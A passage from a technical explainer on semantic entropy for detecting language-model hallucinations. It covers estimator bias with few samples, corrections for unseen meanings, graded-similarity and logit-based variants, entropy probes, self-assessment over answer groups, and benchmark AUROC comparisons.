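| 9, 1 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.33 |
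| 6, 4 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 5, 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 5 | 1.23 |
| Ten groups of 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 2.30 |

The third and fifth rows have the same agreement share, but the fifth has almost twice the entropy because the answers outside its largest group are spread over four groups instead of one. The two scores can also rank results in opposite orders: an even split between two answers looks less confident than a 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 split by agreement share, but more confident by entropy. Which ranking is more useful depends on the purpose. Someone about to act on the most common answer mainly wants to know how often it comes up, while someone looking for signs that the model is guessing may care more about how scattered the answers are.

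The number of groups is a surprisingly good score given how much information it ignores. In tests by Kuhn and colleagues, its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.79, against 0.83 for semantic entropy. The gap was wider on CoQA, at 0.66 against 0.77. There, questions the model answered correctly averaged 1.27 groups, and those it answered wrongly averaged 1.77. Most questions therefore had only one or two groups, so the count could not make fine distinctions between them.

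### What ten samples leave out

Ten samples can contain at most ten meanings, so their discrete entropy cannot exceed ln 10, or 2.30. With five samples, the maximum is 1.61. A model that spreads its answers evenly over 20 meanings has a true entropy of 3.00, so ten samples will always underestimate it.

The estimate is also too low on average when the true entropy is well below the ceiling. For example, a model that answers Paris with probability 0.9 and London with probability 0.1 has a true entropy of 0.33. There is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that all ten samples are Paris, which gives a score of zero. Other sets contain London two or three times and score too high, but not by enough to compensate. The discrete score averages 0.27 over all possible sets of ten.

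When there are many possible meanings, most of this bias comes from meanings that never appear in the sample. *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) simulates a distribution over 1,000 outcomes with a true entropy of 4.37. One sample contained only 141 outcomes. The 859 missing outcomes had a combined probability, called the missing mass, of less than 5%, yet they accounted for most of the underestimate. Rare outcomes contribute more to the entropy than their probability suggests, because each probability p is multiplied by −ln p, which grows as p shrinks.

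Sampling settings can rule out rare meanings. Farquhar and colleagues restricted each step to the 50 most likely tokens and used nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together have 90% of the probability. These limits keep out gibberish, but a meaning that depends on an excluded token won't appear however many samples a researcher draws.

Because of this bias, scores from different numbers of samples are not comparable. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) reports the entropy over groups of equivalent programs that GPT-4o wrote for 175 programming problems. The average rose from 1.22 with five samples to 2.23 with 30, then grew much more slowly. The model and problems were the same, so a cut-off chosen with five samples would flag far too many answers with 30.

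Pishehvar and colleagues divide the entropy by ln k, where k is the number of samples, to make scores comparable across sample sizes. This puts every score between 0 and 1, but the score still depends on k. If a model's true entropy is 0.33 and the estimate is accurate, the normalized score is about 0.14 with 10 samples and 0.07 with 100. The division suits cases where more samples keep adding new meanings, but it overcorrects when there are only two or three meanings to find.

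### Estimating the number of unseen meanings

Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a limited number of sightings. If they have seen many species only once, there are probably others they have not seen. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, which is the total probability of the unseen groups, is roughly f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of groups with exactly one member and n is the number of samples. If ten samples fall into groups of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the estimate is 0.4.

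McCabe and colleagues use this idea to estimate the "semantic alphabet size", the total number of meanings the model could produce in answer to the question. With k observed groups, the Good–Turing version is

|S| = kn / (n − f₁)

which gives 5 × 10/6, or 8.3 meanings, in this example. The formula treats the share of probability seen as if it were the share of meanings seen. Unseen meanings tend to be rarer than observed ones, so the true number is often higher.

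The formula also divides by zero if every sample has a different meaning, and it returns the observed number of groups unchanged if no group has exactly one member. McCabe et al. therefore combine it with a second estimate, which links the answers in a network according to how strongly they entail each other. This estimate is close to the number of clusters in the network but can take fractional values when clusters are partly connected. The hybrid estimate is the larger of the two, or the network estimate alone when all the samples differ in meaning.

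The alphabet size then corrects the entropy. Each group's share is multiplied by k/|S|, which leaves room for unseen meanings, and the result is called q below. Each term is also divided by the probability that a group of that size would appear at all among n samples:

SE ≈ −Σ q ln q / (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)

In the example, q is 0.36 for the large group and 0.06 for each small one. A meaning with probability 0.06 appears in only 46% of sets of ten answers, so the correction assumes roughly one missing meaning for each one observed. This raises the entropy from 1.23 to 1.84.

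Any such correction can overshoot for a particular set of samples. If ten samples divide 9 to 1, the Good–Turing version raises the score from 0.33 to 0.53, which is too high if the model has just two answers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. But averaged over all possible sets of ten samples from that model, the corrected score is 0.35, closer to the true 0.33 than the uncorrected 0.27. When all ten samples agree, the Good–Turing correction leaves the score at zero.

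McCabe and colleagues tested the hybrid correction on five models of up to 12 billion parameters and four question sets. Nobody knows a model's true semantic entropy, so they compared each ten-sample estimate with one from 100 samples that also used token probabilities. The hybrid had the lowest mean squared error in all 20 combinations of model and question set. For Llama 3.1 8B, the error fell from 1.68 to 0.80 on biomedical questions and from 0.68 to 0.45 on HotpotQA, whose questions come with supporting text. The 100-sample benchmark probably misses some meanings too, so the remaining underestimate may be larger than measured. The tests also took the groups as given, and a judge that splits equivalent answers into separate groups can raise the score enough to hide the underestimate.

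A later paper, *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026), estimates the missing mass by trying a value m, scaling the observed shares down to make room for it, and spreading m over an estimated number of unseen meanings. The method then calculates how much probability ten samples from that distribution would miss on average, and accepts m if the result equals m. In simulations with 72 distributions and ten samples each, it had the lowest average error whenever there were more possible outcomes than samples. The simulations also showed that the older methods with the least bias in these cases tended to vary most from one set of samples to the next.

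A more accurate entropy is not necessarily better at finding wrong answers. Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Unseen Mass*, developed another correction that combines Good–Turing with a network of answers, and compared it with uncorrected scores. The error below is the average gap between the estimated number of meanings and the number found in 100 samples, and the AUROC is an average over four datasets:

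| Samples | Error, simple count | Error, corrected count | AUROC, uncorrected entropy | AUROC, corrected entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.18 | 2.86 | 0.671 | 0.694 |
| 8 | 3.83 | 2.83 | 0.703 | 0.709 |
| 10 | 3.65 | 3.01 | 0.705 | 0.694 |

The corrected count is more accurate in every row, but with ten samples the corrected entropy is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a correction that raises them all equally has no effect on it, but one that adds noise can lower it. The differences are small, and the paper also reports clearly lower AUROCs for a separate "discrete semantic entropy", although its definition appears to match that of the uncorrected entropy. McCabe and colleagues, by contrast, found that their corrected entropy detected errors better than other versions of semantic entropy with ten samples, but their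 estimates of alphabet size alone ranked higher still.

### Using the probability of unseen answers

When token probabilities are available, there is a more direct way to find the missing mass: add up the probabilities of the distinct answers in the sample and subtract the total from one. The 2024 estimator loses this information when it rescales the groups. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, show the loss with a question about whose coronation William Walton wrote the march "Crown Imperial" for. They imagine two models that give the same five answers, two of which are spellings of "George VI":

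| Meaning | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| George VI | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Queen Elizabeth II | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Queen Elizabeth | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Edward VIII | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Answers not in the sample | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Semantic entropy after rescaling | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Evidential semantic entropy | 1.27 | 1.52 |

Model B puts most of its probability on answers nobody has seen, but rescaling makes the two models look identical. (The paper prints a semantic entropy of 2 for both, which is the entropy in bits of the five separate strings. Its evidential scores, also in bits, are 1.83 and 2.20.)

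Evidential semantic entropy uses evidence theory, an extension of probability theory that can assign probability to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. Here the five mutually exclusive meanings are George VI, Elizabeth II, some other Queen Elizabeth, Edward VIII and anything else. "Queen Elizabeth" could mean Elizabeth II or another Queen Elizabeth, so its probability goes to that pair, and the probability of unseen answers goes to all five meanings together. To get a score, the method divides each amount equally among the meanings it covers and takes the entropy of the resulting distribution. For model A, George VI receives 0.5 plus a fifth of the 0.2 for unseen answers, a total of 0.54. Elizabeth II receives 0.1, plus half of the 0.1 for "Queen Elizabeth" and 0.04 from the unseen answers, a total of 0.19.

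The variant that Aichberger and colleagues found to work best retains some of the same information. It rescales the probabilities used as weights but not those inside the logarithm, which is equivalent to adding −ln(total observed probability) to the semantic entropy. This gives 1.30 for model A and 1.99 for model B.

Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues tested their method with five samples per question on ten models and four datasets. It had a higher AUROC than each of seven other scores in a clear majority of the 40 combinations, and its advantage was greatest with few samples, but individual gains were modest. For Llama 2 7B, AUROC rose from 0.817 to 0.832 on TriviaQA and from 0.860 to 0.886 on arithmetic word problems, and fell from 0.776 to 0.773 on SQuAD. On the arithmetic problems, the probability of unseen answers alone reached 0.892, higher than the full method, which suggests that much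 of the benefit comes from this quantity.

The evidential score can also distinguish between questions on which all the samples agree. When asked who created the fictional Sergeant Cuff, Falcon 40B named Charles Dickens instead of Wilkie Collins, and the semantic entropy of its answers was zero. Unseen answers had a probability of 0.20, which gave an evidential score of 0.33. But a question that the model answered correctly also had a score above zero, at 0.20, so the two scores differed only in size.

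The method needs token probabilities, and it works only for short answers. Any exact long sentence has a tiny probability, so the sampled answers cover almost none of the total, even if all the model's possible answers would mean the same thing. Length normalization cannot help, because the method requires the probabilities of all possible answers to add up to one, and normalized probabilities generally don't.

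### How many samples, and at what temperature

Ten samples became the usual number partly because more did not seem to help. Kuhn and colleagues tried up to 20 per question on CoQA with three model sizes and found no significant improvement beyond ten. This is compatible with the large bias at ten samples, since scores that are far too low can still rank questions in roughly the right order. Fewer samples may be enough when each question is narrow. To check individual claims in GPT-4's biographies, Farquhar and colleagues turned each claim into questions, sampled three new answers to each question and added the original claim. With four answers per question, the maximum entropy is ln 4, or 1.39.

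Temperature affects both the variety of the samples and the entropy being estimated. In the earlier example of two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the entropy is 0.50 at temperature 1, 0.22 at temperature 0.5 and 0.64 at temperature 2. Temperature 1 has the advantage of leaving the model's own probabilities unchanged, but none of these values is the model's "real" uncertainty in a way that would settle which temperature to use.

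Kuhn and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.5 worked best on both CoQA and TriviaQA. Too little variety among the answers made the score less accurate. A form of beam search, which concentrates on the most likely answers, reduced a measure of variety from 0.490 to 0.258 and AUROC from 0.758 to 0.735. At high temperatures on CoQA, ordinary length-normalized entropy beat semantic entropy because the judge could not reliably group garbled answers.

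Farquhar and colleagues still got good results at temperature 1 the following year, but with models tuned for chat or instructions, a different judge and the weighted estimator. The estimator may explain part of the difference, since the 2023 formula gives a stray answer as much weight as the main one, and higher temperatures produce more stray answers. The optimum of 0.5 may therefore not hold for other set-ups. A lower temperature can also hide errors. *HACK* (2025) tested Mistral models and found even more wrong answers with low semantic entropy at temperature 0.5 than at temperature 1.

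Temperature further complicates estimators that use token probabilities. According to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025), common software such as vLLM and the OpenAI interface typically returns probabilities calculated at temperature 1, whatever temperature produced the samples. A researcher who samples at temperature 0.5 and uses these probabilities unadjusted mixes two distributions. Discrete semantic entropy avoids this mismatch because it describes only the distribution that produced the samples.

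### Steering samples toward different meanings

Random sampling often repeats the same answer, which costs computing time and reveals no new meanings. Aichberger and colleagues propose a method called Semantically Diverse Language Generation (SDLG), which deliberately looks for likely answers with different meanings. It starts from one answer and then:

1. Scores each token in the answer by how much it matters to the meaning. An NLI model compares the answer with itself, and the method calculates which tokens would have to change to turn the verdict from entailment to contradiction.
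2. Scores possible replacements by how far they would push the meaning in that direction, and by how likely the language model considers them at that point.
3. Makes the replacement with the best average score, discards everything after it, and lets the model finish the answer.
4. Returns to the original answer and repeats the process with the next-best replacement.

If a model answers "Albert Einstein did" when asked who proposed the theory of relativity, the method might replace "Einstein" with "Schweitzer" and let the model continue. If the model is uncertain, the answer might become "Albert Schweitzer proposed the theory of relativity", which adds a new meaning. If the model is confident in the original answer, the result might be "Albert Schweitzer didn't, but Albert Einstein did", which belongs in the original group. The replacement therefore tests for uncertainty and does not create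 it by itself.

Steered answers are not random samples, so counting them would greatly exaggerate the model's uncertainty. SDLG corrects for this with importance sampling, which weights each answer by its probability under the model divided by its probability under the steered procedure. This ratio equals the model's original probability for the replacement token. If the model would have chosen "Schweitzer" once in a thousand times, the resulting answer counts for a thousandth of an ordinary one. The derivation assumes that the position of the replacement is effectively certain for a given answer, which Aichberger and colleagues call a strong assumption. The agreement share and the number of groups are unweighted, so they do not have their usual meaning for steered answers.

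On CoQA, ten answers from SDLG formed 74% more groups than ten random samples. One TruthfulQA question asks when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed. The model first answered 4 July 1776, which is labelled wrong in the dataset, and five random samples repeated it. Five answers from SDLG gave five other dates, including 2 August 1776.

When the weighted estimator was used in both cases, SDLG raised AUROC for OPT-30B from 0.864 to 0.927 on TruthfulQA, from 0.831 to 0.840 on TriviaQA and from 0.767 to 0.768 on CoQA. SDLG found many more meanings on CoQA, but this made almost no difference to detecting errors, perhaps because most of the extra meanings had little weight. SDLG also used at least 15% to 33% less computation on average, depending on the dataset, because it reuses the beginning of the first answer. It requires token probabilities and a way to make the model continue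 from a chosen opening, so it is of little use with a service that returns only finished text.

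## Graded similarity, model internals and self-assessment as refinements

Sorting answers into groups discards information about how close the groups are. "Apple" and "granny smith" end up in separate groups, just as "apple" and "house" do. Semantic entropy is also zero whenever all the samples agree, whether the model assigned their tokens probabilities near 0.99 or near 0.6. Several methods published since 2024 try to recover some of this information.

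### Kernel language entropy

Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, replace the groups with a matrix of similarities between every pair of answers. Take the earlier question about BSkyB's digital service, to which Llama 2 Chat answered "1 October 1998" twice and "1998" once. The judge put the year in a group of its own, which gives a discrete semantic entropy of 0.64. The same grouping can be written as a matrix:

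| | 1 October 1998 | 1 October 1998 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 October 1998** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| **1 October 1998** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| **1998** | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

Multiplying a matrix by certain vectors only rescales them, and the scaling factors are its eigenvalues. Here (1, 1, 0) becomes (2/3, 2/3, 0), so one eigenvalue is 2/3. The vector (0, 0, 1) gives 1/3 and (1, −1, 0) gives 0. A matrix can serve as a kernel, a consistent table of similarities, if it is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. If its diagonal also adds up to one, so do the eigenvalues, and they can be treated like probabilities. The von Neumann entropy, a measure borrowed from quantum mechanics, is the ordinary entropy of the eigenvalues λ:

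VNE(K) = −Σ λ ln λ

With eigenvalues of 2/3, 1/3 and 0, it is 0.64, the same as the discrete semantic entropy.

The match holds for any grouping. The matrix above is block-diagonal, with its non-zero entries forming one square block per group. If a group of m answers with total probability p has a block whose entries are all p/m, each row of the block adds up to p. The vector of ones is then an eigenvector of the block with eigenvalue p, and the block's other eigenvalues are zero. The non-zero eigenvalues of the whole matrix are therefore the group probabilities, so its von Neumann entropy equals the semantic entropy.

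A kernel can also contain values between these extremes. Suppose the year and the full date have a similarity of 0.8, so that the four zeros in the table become 0.8/3, or 0.27. The vector (1, −1, 0) still has eigenvalue 0. Vectors of the form (1, 1, x) give λ² − λ + 0.08 = 0, so the other eigenvalues are 0.91 and 0.09. The entropy falls from 0.64 to 0.30, which makes the false alarm much weaker, and it would reach zero at a similarity of 1.

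Nikitin and colleagues' best version obtains the similarities from an NLI model:

1. Compare every pair of answers in both directions. Each direction scores 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, and the sum is the weight of the link between the two answers.
2. Put the weights in a matrix W and each answer's total weight on the diagonal of a matrix D. The difference L = D − W is called the graph Laplacian.
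3. Calculate the heat kernel, K = e^(−tL). Its entries describe how much heat placed on one answer would reach each of the others in time t, if heat flowed along the links.
4. Rescale K so that each of the N diagonal entries is 1/N, then take the von Neumann entropy.

With the default t of 0.3 and an ordinary Laplacian, ten answers score 0.15 if they all entail one another and 2.30 if they all contradict one another. If every label is neutral, partial credit lowers the score to 1.30, whereas semantic entropy would treat the answers as ten different meanings and give 2.30. Heat also spreads along chains of links, so two contradictory answers gain some similarity if both are linked to a third.

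If t is too large, the heat evens out and the entropy falls towards zero even when the answers are only weakly linked. Nikitin and colleagues choose t by adding links to artificial graphs and observing how fast the entropy falls, so they don't need questions with known answers. Their default settings did about as well as settings tuned on 100 questions per dataset.

The table gives AUROCs for their two largest models, with ten samples per question:

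| Questions | Llama 2 70B Chat: semantic entropy | Llama: P(True) | Llama: heat kernel | Falcon 40B Instruct: semantic entropy | Falcon: P(True) | Falcon: heat kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical (BioASQ) | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Search queries (NQ) | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SQuAD | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Arithmetic word problems (SVAMP) | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
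| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

The heat kernel beats semantic entropy in nine of the ten comparisons, often by a wide margin, but for Llama, P(True) is nearly as good as the heat kernel on every dataset except TriviaQA. Across 60 combinations of model and dataset, the new score beat the older ones significantly for instruction-tuned models but only marginally for models without instruction tuning. The prompt asked for full sentences, and the judge, DeBERTa, often splits these into too many groups. Some of the gain may therefore come from reducing the effect of the judge's mistakes, and a better judge could produce that part of the gain too.

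The method works with text alone, but it has to compare every pair of answers, which greedy grouping usually avoids. The matrix arithmetic adds almost no computation.

A more basic objection is that answers can be close in meaning and still disagree on a fact. Nikitin and colleagues illustrate their method with answers that name Kolmogorov and Laplace, and count it as a success that the similarity between them lowers the uncertainty. But knowing that both are mathematicians is little help to someone who needs one name.

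### A nearest-neighbour score

In *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) use pairwise similarities without a graph or eigenvalues. They start from the observation that newer models write longer answers. On five question sets, answers averaged 4.1 words for Llama 3.1 8B and 4.9 for Phi-3-mini, compared with 2.3 for Llama 2 7B. On SQuAD, longer answers were associated with more semantic groups (rank correlation 0.83). When every answer has its own group, discrete semantic entropy is always at its maximum, regardless of what the answers are.

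The new score compares each answer aᵢ with every answer aⱼ, including itself, using a similarity function f:

SNNE = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp(f(aᵢ, aⱼ)/τ)

The exponential gives close neighbours most of the weight, so one odd answer has less effect than it would on a plain average. The scale factor τ controls how much more weight close neighbours get. With τ = 0.1, three identical answers score −11.10, the three BSkyB answers −10.59 (again with a similarity of 0.8), and three unrelated answers −10.00. The negative values do not affect AUROC. Setting f to τ ln(1/n) within a group and minus infinity between groups makes the inner sum equal to the group's share of the samples, and the formula then gives discrete semantic entropy.

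Nguyen and colleagues found that their score had higher average AUROCs than semantic entropy on the five question sets with both newer models. On SQuAD with Llama 3.1 8B, the advantage was largest when the answers formed many groups. The score also ranked outputs by quality better on two summarization and two translation datasets with Phi-3-mini. In the same comparison, the heat-kernel version of kernel language entropy did worse than discrete semantic entropy on Llama 3.1 8B. The large gains that Nikitin and colleagues reported for full-sentence answers therefore may not carry over to other models and prompts.

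The basic version needs only text, and one variant also uses token probabilities to weight the answers. Users have to choose τ and a similarity function, which can be word overlap, NLI scores or the cosine similarity of embeddings. Code and mathematical expressions would need their own similarity function.

### Semantic Energy

Graded similarity doesn't help when all the samples say the same thing in nearly the same words. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses logits for such cases. Logits are the raw scores a model computes for every possible next token. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. It preserves the differences between logits but discards their overall level. If only two tokens are possible, logits of 10 and 8 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 4 and 2. Ma and colleagues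 argue that the overall level is informative, citing earlier findings that logits tend to be higher for inputs that resemble the training data.

The method groups the samples as usual, then averages the logits of the chosen tokens within each answer. The score for a group is

U = −(1/n) Σ z̄(s), summed over the answers s in the group

where z̄(s) is the average logit of answer s and n is the total number of samples. The name comes from physics, where lower energy means a more stable state, and a lower U means more confidence. If five samples agree and their average logit is 20, U is −20. If five samples agree on another question with an average logit of 15, U is −15, although semantic entropy is zero for both. If only three of five answers belong to the group and their average logit is 20, U is −12. The score therefore reflects both the size of the group and the level of the logits.

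The table compares AUROCs on TriviaQA and on a Chinese-language set of factual questions. The last column includes only questions whose samples formed a single group. Semantic entropy gives all of these questions the same score, so its AUROC there is necessarily 0.5.

| Model and questions | Semantic entropy, all questions | Semantic Energy, all questions | Semantic Energy, one group only |
|---|---|---|---|
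| Qwen3-8B, Chinese questions | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.621 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, Chinese questions | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.589 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.658 |

The single-group results average 0.63, which is useful for deciding which answers to check first, but too weak to clear an answer as safe.

The experiments also don't show that raw logits are necessary. Semantic entropy was the only competing method, and ordinary token probabilities can also differ between questions whose sampled answers all agree. For example, the evidential score of Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues uses the probability of unseen answers to tell such questions apart.

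The energy score also has a theoretical problem. Standard training constrains only a model's probabilities, and adding the same amount to every logit changes the energy but not those probabilities. Ma and colleagues concede that logits are not strictly energies, and attribute their energy-like behaviour to side effects of how networks are initialised and regularised. Using one cut-off for different models is therefore risky. The method also needs logits, which rules out services that return only text or normalised probabilities.

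### Semantic entropy probes

Drawing five to ten extra answers multiplies the computation needed for generation by about the same factor. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by predicting semantic entropy from a single answer. As a model processes text, each layer produces a hidden state for every token, a long list of numbers that later layers use. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers.

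To train a probe, the researchers record the hidden state at a chosen layer while the model writes its most likely answer to each question in a set. They also sample ten answers per question at temperature 1 and calculate the discrete semantic entropy. They then split the questions into high and low entropy, choosing the threshold that keeps the scores on each side as close as possible to their own average. Logistic regression is trained to predict from the hidden state which side a question falls on. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The training uses no information about which answers are correct.

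Once trained, the probe adds almost no computation. It can use the hidden state near the end of the answer or at the last token of the question. The probe is slightly less accurate at the question token, but using it there would let a system decline a question without generating an answer.

Across several models and datasets, the probes predicted high or low entropy with AUROCs between about 0.7 and 0.95. When Kossen and colleagues added a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question, the accuracy of Llama 2 7B rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted probability of high entropy, which was concentrated around 0.9 without the passage, also fell, although the probe had been trained without passages. Some of the highest AUROCs are less impressive because BioASQ contains many yes-or-no questions, which allow few meanings, so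 a probe can do well there by recognising the type of question.

For detecting wrong answers, the natural rival is an accuracy probe, a classifier trained on the same hidden states but with labels for right and wrong answers. On the kinds of question used in training, the two were about equal, with average differences in AUROC from 0.020 in favour of accuracy probes to 0.028 in favour of semantic entropy probes. On question sets left out of training, semantic entropy probes were better for every model:

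| Model | Answer length | AUROC advantage on new question sets |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Short | 0.105 |
| Phi-3 Mini | Short | 0.099 |
| Llama 2 7B | Short | 0.077 |
| Llama 2 70B | Short | 0.079 |
| Llama 2 70B | Full sentence | 0.022 |
| Llama 3 70B | Full sentence | 0.062 |

One plausible reason is that an accuracy probe learns which topics the model gets wrong in the training set, and this knowledge does not transfer. Semantic entropy is also a property of the model's own output distribution, so the hidden states may encode it more directly than they encode whether an answer is correct.

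The probes were less accurate than the full method with ten samples, but they need much less computation. The saving is worthwhile only when a system answers many questions, because each model needs its own probe and its own sampled training set. The probes also require access to hidden states. Because they are trained to predict semantic entropy, there is little reason to expect them to flag errors that semantic entropy scores as confident.

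### Showing the groups back to the model

P(True) has a model assess one answer at a time, while semantic entropy does not use self-assessment. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima et al., 2026) combines the two approaches. The model first gives its most likely answer, then a few more sampled at temperature 0.5. An NLI model groups these answers, using a looser rule than mutual entailment that also accepts pairs labelled neutral in both directions. One answer from each group becomes an option in a multiple-choice question, together with "None of the above".

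For the question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?", the options might be (A) Paris, (B) Rome, (C) Berlin and (D) None of the above. The prompt ends just before the answer letter, and the confidence score is the probability that the model assigns to the letter of its original answer, such as 0.7 for A if it answered Paris. When all the samples agree, the options are the shared answer and "None of the above", so the score can still vary even though semantic entropy would be zero.

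The gains over semantic entropy are large. With eight extra samples, some of the AUROCs were:

| Model | TriviaQA: semantic entropy | TriviaQA: self-assessment | Natural Questions: semantic entropy | Natural Questions: self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.833 | 0.927 | 0.809 | 0.846 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.844 | 0.940 | 0.799 | 0.850 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.844 | 0.935 | 0.812 | 0.853 |
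| Gemma-3-27B | 0.831 | 0.924 | 0.708 | 0.821 |

With two extra samples, self-assessment scored 0.933 and 0.840 for Qwen2.5-32B on the two datasets, against 0.871 and 0.812 for semantic entropy with 16. Every method did worse on one-sentence summaries of news articles, where self-assessment scored 0.797 for the same model, against 0.697 for semantic entropy with eight samples. However, semantic entropy was not always a strong baseline. On TriviaQA, the plain probability of Qwen2.5-32B's original answer needed no extra samples and scored 0.883, higher than semantic entropy with any number of samples tested.

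Sampling answers and merging equivalent ones both contribute to the method's performance. Without sampling, the method reduces to P(True), and the AUROC for Qwen2.5-32B on Natural Questions drops from 0.850 to 0.785. Without merging, every sample becomes its own option, and the AUROC drops to 0.741 because equivalent options such as "Paris" and "It's Paris" split the probability.

The scores are also probabilities, which makes them easier to interpret than an entropy. With Qwen2.5-32B on TriviaQA, their Brier score was 0.084, compared with 0.117 for P(True) and 0.120 for semantic entropy rescaled from 0 to 1. Reversing the order of the options usually changed the AUROC by less than 0.01, but lowered it by 0.024 for Gemma-3-27B on Natural Questions.

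Cao and colleagues also trained probes to predict their score. One trained on TriviaQA did better on Natural Questions than a semantic entropy probe or an accuracy probe.

Self-assessment needs an NLI model, one more generated token and the probabilities of the option letters, so it can't be used in this form with services that hide token probabilities. The Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested were base versions, which lack the post-training that turns a model into an assistant. Post-training can change how well a model's choice probabilities track correctness, so the results may not apply to the versions most people use.

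### How much the model's internals add

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli et al., 2026) surveys existing methods and classifies them by the point in a model's computation from which they take their signal. Each layer's components produce updates that add up to a hidden state. The final hidden state determines the token probabilities, which determine the distribution over meanings. Each step discards information, because different updates can produce the same hidden state and different wordings can have the same meaning. Earlier points therefore contain at least as much information as later ones, but that information may be harder to extract.

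To find out how much the extra information helps, Liang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether answers were correct. The first used features of the meanings in 20 samples and the model's most likely answer. The others added features from successively earlier points. The table shows their AUROCs, along with where the survey places the methods above:

| Earliest point observed | Methods placed there | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, PopQA | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, TriviaQA |
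|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings | Kernel language entropy, self-assessment over groups | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.882 |
| Token probabilities | Semantic Energy, nearest-neighbour score | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Hidden states | Semantic entropy probes | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.899 |
| Component updates | None of these | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.900 |

Some of the survey's classifications are debatable. It puts the nearest-neighbour score under token probabilities because one version measures word overlap, but versions that use NLI scores or embeddings compare meanings. Self-assessment groups answers by meaning but takes its final score from token probabilities, so the survey classifies P(True) under them.

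Adding internal features to sampled meanings raised AUROC by only about 0.02 to 0.04 in these three columns, and by about 0.01 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The gain from hidden states was largest for errors the model made with high token probabilities. These figures come from classifiers trained on correctness labels. Every row includes the 20 samples, so the figures do not measure how well hidden states could replace sampling. Liang and colleagues describe a trade-off between sampling for every question and training a probe in advance.

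## How well the score predicts errors in factual questions

Researchers usually test semantic entropy on factual questions because most have a short, checkable answer. They typically ask a model hundreds or thousands of questions, calculate the semantic entropy for each one, mark the model's answers right or wrong, and calculate the AUROC.

### The first experiments

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT models at four sizes, from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, on about 8,000 questions from each of two datasets, TriviaQA and CoQA. The largest model correctly answered 50.6% of the TriviaQA questions and 82.3% of the CoQA questions, which come with a passage.

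Semantic entropy predicted this model's errors with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Ordinary entropy had lower AUROCs, with or without length normalization, as did a score based on how much wording the samples shared. On TriviaQA, the model's sampled answers formed about twice as many meaning groups for questions it got wrong as for those it got right. Semantic entropy's advantage over length-normalized entropy grew with the number of samples, probably because extra samples often repeat an earlier answer in new words.

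P(True) did much worse than semantic entropy, but the test put P(True) at a disadvantage. Kuhn and colleagues could fit only ten worked examples in the prompt, while the original work on P(True) used 20 and a larger model.

### The 2024 *Nature* study

Farquhar and colleagues tested models trained to chat or follow instructions: three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct, and Mistral 7B Instruct. They used 400 test questions from each of five datasets. Four were factual (TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ and NQ-Open), and the fifth, SVAMP, contains elementary arithmetic problems. They withheld the supporting passages that some datasets include, because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. The models answered in full sentences, and GPT-4 marked each answer by comparing it with a reference answer.

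The table gives the average AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and dataset:

| Score | Labelled data required | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | None | 0.790 |
| P(True) | Up to 20 marked examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Ordinary entropy, length-normalized | None | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on hidden states | 400 marked answers per dataset | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy averaged between 0.78 and 0.81 for each model family and size tested. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so its disadvantage may be smaller for stronger models.

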